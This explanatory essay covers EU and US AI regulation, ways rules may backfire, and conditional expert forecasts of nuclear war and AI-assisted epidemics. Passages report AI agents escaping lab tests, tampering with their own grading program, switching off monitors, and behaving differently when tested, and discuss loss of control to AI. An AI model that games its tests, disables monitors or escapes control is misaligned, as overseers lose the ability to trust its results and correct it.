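The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, says the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

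In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might delay the decision until January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. In *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Italian site Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, regulators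 can act only after the escape. People familiar with the case suggested to Bloomberg a broader argument that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If courts accept it, the law could also influence how companies test.

So far these laws have mostly produced documents and answers to questions, and no one can yet measure their effect on the probability of catastrophe. Some intermediate effects will be easier to check, such as how quickly companies disclose incidents. Google took four months to disclose one. If disclosure times fall to a few days, and fall more for companies that are required to report than for others, the requirement is probably working.

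### How rules might increase the danger

AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to hold back a product. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Companies may therefore pause alone and briefly, or not at all.

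Governments can remove most of this obstacle by imposing the same limit on every company, because companies then don't need to agree on one among themselves. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Competition law also protects safety in some cases. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust any better than the law required. If AI companies had a general exemption from competition law, they could similarly agree not to compete on safeguards. An exemption limited to published safety standards would be less risky.

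Once a rule says which tests a model must pass, managers may stop asking whether the model is dangerous. Suppose staff using their own judgement would catch half of all dangerous models, and a required test would catch 80 percent. Together they would catch 90 percent, if their mistakes are independent. If everyone stops using their judgement once a model passes the test, only 80 percent are caught, which is still better than judgement alone. The rule raises the danger only if the test catches fewer dangerous models than the judgement it replaces.

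That could happen with AI, because tests go out of date quickly and some models behave differently when tested. The usual reply is that a law can also require judgement. The European rules, for example, require companies to assess and reduce risks, not just run a list of tests. Barkett and colleagues propose that a company should have to show that a model is safe before each wider release, instead of leaving others to prove it dangerous. Outside reviewers can also notice what a company's own procedures miss, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. These measures help little if the company itself decides where the important limits lie. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

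A strict law may drive dangerous work to places with laxer rules. Suppose a law halves the risk of the work that stays, while work that moves abroad becomes 50% more dangerous than it was at home. Total risk then rises only if more than half of the work leaves. If the law cuts the risk of the remaining work by just a tenth, total risk rises if more than a sixth leaves. A weak law that is expensive to obey is therefore the most likely to do harm.

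The European rules apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a company that moves must still follow them if it wants to sell there. Large data centres and skilled researchers are also hard to relocate. Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed in San Francisco during the first year of California's law, but its penalties are too low for this to be a strong test of whether regulation drives companies away.

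Companies can also avoid a law without moving work abroad. If rules apply only once a product goes on sale, companies have a reason to keep their most powerful models in-house, where they can use them for research. The July attack began in a test rather than in a product. Amodei proposes to address this by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

### AI's effect on the institutions that govern it

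Legislators may be too slow for AI even if nobody obstructs them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and says AI models went in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A safety rule written for one generation of models may take effect several generations later. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later.

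Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, and thirteen mentioned lobbying. The interviews show what experts worry about but don't measure how often companies get their way.

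*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could make governments less responsive to people. States rely on their citizens' work, taxes and military service, which gives citizens some power over them. If AI took over most of this work, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. This could happen through steps that each make sense to the people taking them and don't look disastrous on their own.

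Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out three steps that an argument for existential catastrophe through loss of control to AI has to prove: people hand important decisions to AI, they lose real influence over the results, and they lose every realistic way of getting it back. Only the last step would make the loss an existential catastrophe, and evidence for the first isn't evidence for the others. For example, a government that uses AI to process tax returns can still switch back to human staff if it has kept the staff, the skills and the legal right to do so.

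They describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control:

gap = AI's capability − society's capacity to control it

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. Control may still be adequate even if the gap is growing, because the original safety margin may have been large.

AI systems have already interfered with the tests used to govern them. In the July incident, the agents tried to tamper with their own grading program. If an agent manipulates a test or switches off a monitor, a company may follow its framework faithfully but rely on false results. In the earlier example, if such behaviour cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, the probability that the framework contains the danger would fall from 68 to 34 percent.

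AI can also strengthen oversight. The agents that OpenAI used in September found weaknesses its engineers had missed, and regulators could use similar tools to check far more records than their staff could read. The companies currently have the best of these tools. A regulator that had to borrow them from the company it was inspecting would need an independent way to check the results.

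## Expert estimates of how far policy changes the odds

Nobody can yet measure whether the new AI laws have made a catastrophe less likely, and the same is true of most rules against rare disasters. Governments still have to choose between policies, so some researchers ask experts for their best guesses. The usual method is conditional forecasting, in which experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, then estimate it again assuming that governments adopt a certain policy. The difference between the two estimates may not be due entirely to the policy.

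### What a conditional forecast measures

Suppose two rival countries may sign an agreement to set up a hotline between their leaders. Over the next twenty years, their relations are equally likely to be good or bad. The probability of nuclear war is 1 percent if relations are good and 9 percent if they are bad. The probability that the countries sign is 80 percent if relations are good and 20 percent if they are bad. The hotline has no effect on the probability of war because the leaders never use it.

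| What the forecaster supposes | Chance that relations are good | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% |
| The countries sign | 80% | 2.6% |
| The countries don't sign | 20% | 7.4% |

A forecaster who knew all this would be right to lower her estimate from 5 to 2.6 percent if she supposed that the countries sign, even though the hotline itself prevents nothing, because signing is evidence of the good relations that keep the peace. The same selection problem makes it hard to tell whether treaties work. It can also make a useful policy look harmful. Governments often adopt safety rules after a frightening accident, so a forecaster who supposes that a rule exists may also assume that the world has become more dangerous.

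Researchers can reduce the problem by telling forecasters to count only what the policy itself would change, but it is hard to check whether people can do this in their heads.

### Six policies against nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues gave forecasters this instruction in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Their study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts had at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a graduate degree.

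Williams and colleagues defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. Ten million people is about 0.1 percent of humanity, so a war could meet this definition and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. The researchers asked how likely such an event was by 2045, and put the same question to 401 members of the public.

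| Group | Median estimate | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

In a second survey, the experts and superforecasters estimated how much six policies would reduce this probability.

| Policy | Reduction, median expert | Reduction, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A secure network lets the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis | 25% | 15% |
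| Every nuclear-armed state reviews how its weapons might be used by accident or mistake, and plans to prevent it | 20% | 10% |
| The five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems, and suspend high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| The US president can no longer order a nuclear launch alone | 10% | 3% |
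| The same five countries, India and Pakistan sign a treaty against making more material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six | 50% | 42% |

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate figures would combine to a reduction of 65 percent. They expected only 50 percent, presumably because several of the policies would prevent the same wars, such as those that start with a misunderstanding. The superforecasters' separate figures combine to a reduction of 36 percent, but they expected 42 percent, perhaps because they thought the policies would strengthen one another. The difference could also come from the method, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person.

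None of the forecasters thought that the crisis network, the reviews, the AI agreement or either treaty would increase the risk. But 8 percent of the experts and 11 percent of the superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase it. They argued that the United States would react more slowly in a crisis and that its threats would be less credible. Defenders of launch on warning make much the same argument.

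The forecasters also considered 17 policies for particular regions, but few people answered each question. For example, ten experts assessed regular high-level talks between the United States and China, and their median estimate was a 25 percent reduction.

### How far experts and superforecasters disagree

The two groups disagree much more about the danger than about the policies. The median expert thought the crisis network would cut the risk by 25 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 15 percent. But because the experts started from a much higher estimate of the risk, their median estimate of the absolute reduction was 0.85 percentage points, more than eight times the superforecasters' 0.1. This gap matters little to an official choosing among the six policies, because both groups rank them in the same order, apart from ties, but it matters to one choosing between the network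 and a vaccine programme, who needs to know the absolute reduction.

Experts also disagree widely. For the crisis network, the middle half of their answers ranged from a 10 percent reduction to a 51 percent reduction. Some supporters pointed to the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders need to talk. Doubters replied that some governments have ignored existing hotlines, or might use a new one to spread false information.

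Forecasters can even disagree about the direction of an effect. In the first survey, about half of the experts said that an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would raise their estimate of a later catastrophe, but roughly 15 percent of participants said it would lower theirs, because the shock might push governments to make nuclear weapons safer.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

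The Forecasting Research Institute applied a similar method to the fear that AI could help people make biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the institute's 2025 study, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

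| What the forecasters supposed | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards on AI models, companies would keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections, and would defend against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The other safeguard was a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA and similar molecules to check both the customer and the sequence. According to TIME, these companies were not legally required to screen sequences when the study came out.

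In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and AI safeguards and DNA-order screening together remove 0.85 of them, or about nine-tenths. A legislature that could pass only one of these measures couldn't tell from the combined figure how much it would achieve alone. Suppose a plotter needs both AI advice and a DNA order. If each safeguard independently stopped two-thirds of the extra plots, together they would stop eight-ninths, close to the experts' figure. But the total would be nearly the same if screening stopped nine-tenths and the AI safeguards stopped none.

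Experts seem more certain that policy measures help than about how much they help. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that many participants at a January 2026 expert meeting were confident that layers of protection, including AI safeguards and DNA screening, could already reduce the risk meaningfully. But they said that uncertain biological data make it hard to set a credible baseline or track changes from it.

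Both studies therefore estimate the effects of particular rules about AI, but not of broad laws such as the EU's AI Act. A panel's confidence in DNA screening is also not evidence about whether rules meant to keep AI systems under human control would work.

### A forecast that reality overtook

Most of the forecasters in the biological study did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 already did.

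Taken literally, their answers imply that the annual risk then rose to 1.5 percent, but a later survey by the institute casts doubt on this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The question covered a slightly broader outcome, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was still 0.3 percent.

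The two answers suggest that people are poor at predicting what they will believe after an event. They don't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels were different and superforecasters made up a somewhat larger share of the second. If people do predict their beliefs poorly, experts who estimated 0.4 percent with safeguards in place might also give a different number once the safeguards are introduced. The best check would be to ask the original experts again, which the institute told TIME it planned to do.

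### An experiment with a known result

The later panel also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

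| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages correspond to about five successful people without AI and four with it, so the experiment can't show whether AI helped a little. But if AI had enabled 27 percent of novices to succeed, four or fewer successes would have been extremely unlikely, so the panel clearly overestimated how many would succeed with AI.

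Although the virologists knew the most about laboratory work, they made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. But the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and this is only one experiment.

One panel expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a difficult test, while another overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory, so simply assuming that AI is further along than experts think won't correct such forecasts. The mistakes also affect the estimated value of safeguards, because blocking AI advice prevents few epidemics if the advice isn't much use, though that could change with better models. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time after learning the laboratory result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from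 0.3 to 0.2 percent, but it would rise to 0.7 percent if a future experiment found that AI multiplied beginners' success by five.

### Why reality can't settle most of these estimates

Forecasters of nuclear war get almost no feedback on their predictions, unlike weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median probability of 20 percent for a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack happened, but the estimate may still have been right, because an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

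Waiting until 2045 won't do much to show which forecast in the nuclear study is right either. Suppose someone now thinks the experts' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent are equally likely to be correct. If there has been no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, she should be only 51 percent confident in the superforecasters' figure. Estimates of a policy's effect are even harder to check, because we can observe what happens with the crisis network or without it, but not both.

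Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within one to six months. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that they are accurate over longer periods. As a partial substitute for such evidence, they asked each participant to predict the experts' median estimate. The third of experts who did worst at this gave a median probability of 25 percent for a nuclear catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the third who did best. People with this skill do seem to be more accurate on ordinary political questions, though the evidence is limited and the skill doesn't protect against errors that all the experts share.

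### Who answers, and what they consider

The nuclear panel came disproportionately from the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. It included a good number of South Asians but very few people from Eastern Europe or East Asia, so it had little first-hand knowledge of how Russian, Chinese or North Korean leaders think. The survey was in English only, and few participants had worked in government. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 experts and advertised more widely, and 110 people completed the first survey. People who think nuclear war is a serious danger may have been more willing to spend hours on the survey.

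The word "expert" can also cover a wide range of people. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 14 people in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks counted as experts on biological risk, and eight of them were graduate students.

The choice of questions can influence the results too. All six general policies in the nuclear study either restrain nuclear weapons or make their accidental use less likely. Williams and colleagues admit that their list may lean toward such policies, and some experts think stronger arsenals would prevent war through deterrence. A panel that considers only one side's proposals will make that approach look better supported than it is. Asking about one policy after another may also suggest to respondents that each policy must have some effect.

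Long surveys also produce mistakes. Of the 151 participants, 50 gave at least one answer that contradicted another or their own written reasons, for example by saying that an event would lower the risk and that its absence would lower it too. The researchers dropped these answers, fewer than 5 percent of the total, but consistent answers can still be little more than guesses.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

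A government that refuses to estimate a policy's effect still acts on some belief about it. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that forecasts influence policy even when no one calls them forecasts. It quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which hawks wanted the option most likely to force out the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted the option least likely to lead to nuclear catastrophe. The hawks' advice depended on how small that risk was, and putting a number on the risk would have let others challenge their judgment.

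Words can hide such differences. In 1961 the American military chiefs thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Another study that year found that numerical forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad categories like these.

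Numerical estimates also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two officials who both call the crisis network "worthwhile" may not notice that one expects it to prevent eight times as much risk as the other. If they compare estimates, they can see the gap and ask whether they disagree about the network or about the danger of war.

Sometimes the disagreement between the panels doesn't matter. If the crisis network cost $1 billion and reduced the probability of a nuclear war that killed 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, as the superforecasters estimated, it would save an expected 10,000 lives at $100,000 each. On the experts' estimate, each life would cost about $12,000. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness, partly because a nuclear war could kill many more than 10 million people, but a higher death toll would make the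 network more cost-effective. Even if the superforecasters overestimated the reduction tenfold, the network would cost $1 million per life saved, well below what rich countries often spend to prevent a death. It would be a poor investment only if the panels were wrong by much more than that, or if it made war more likely, which none of them expected.
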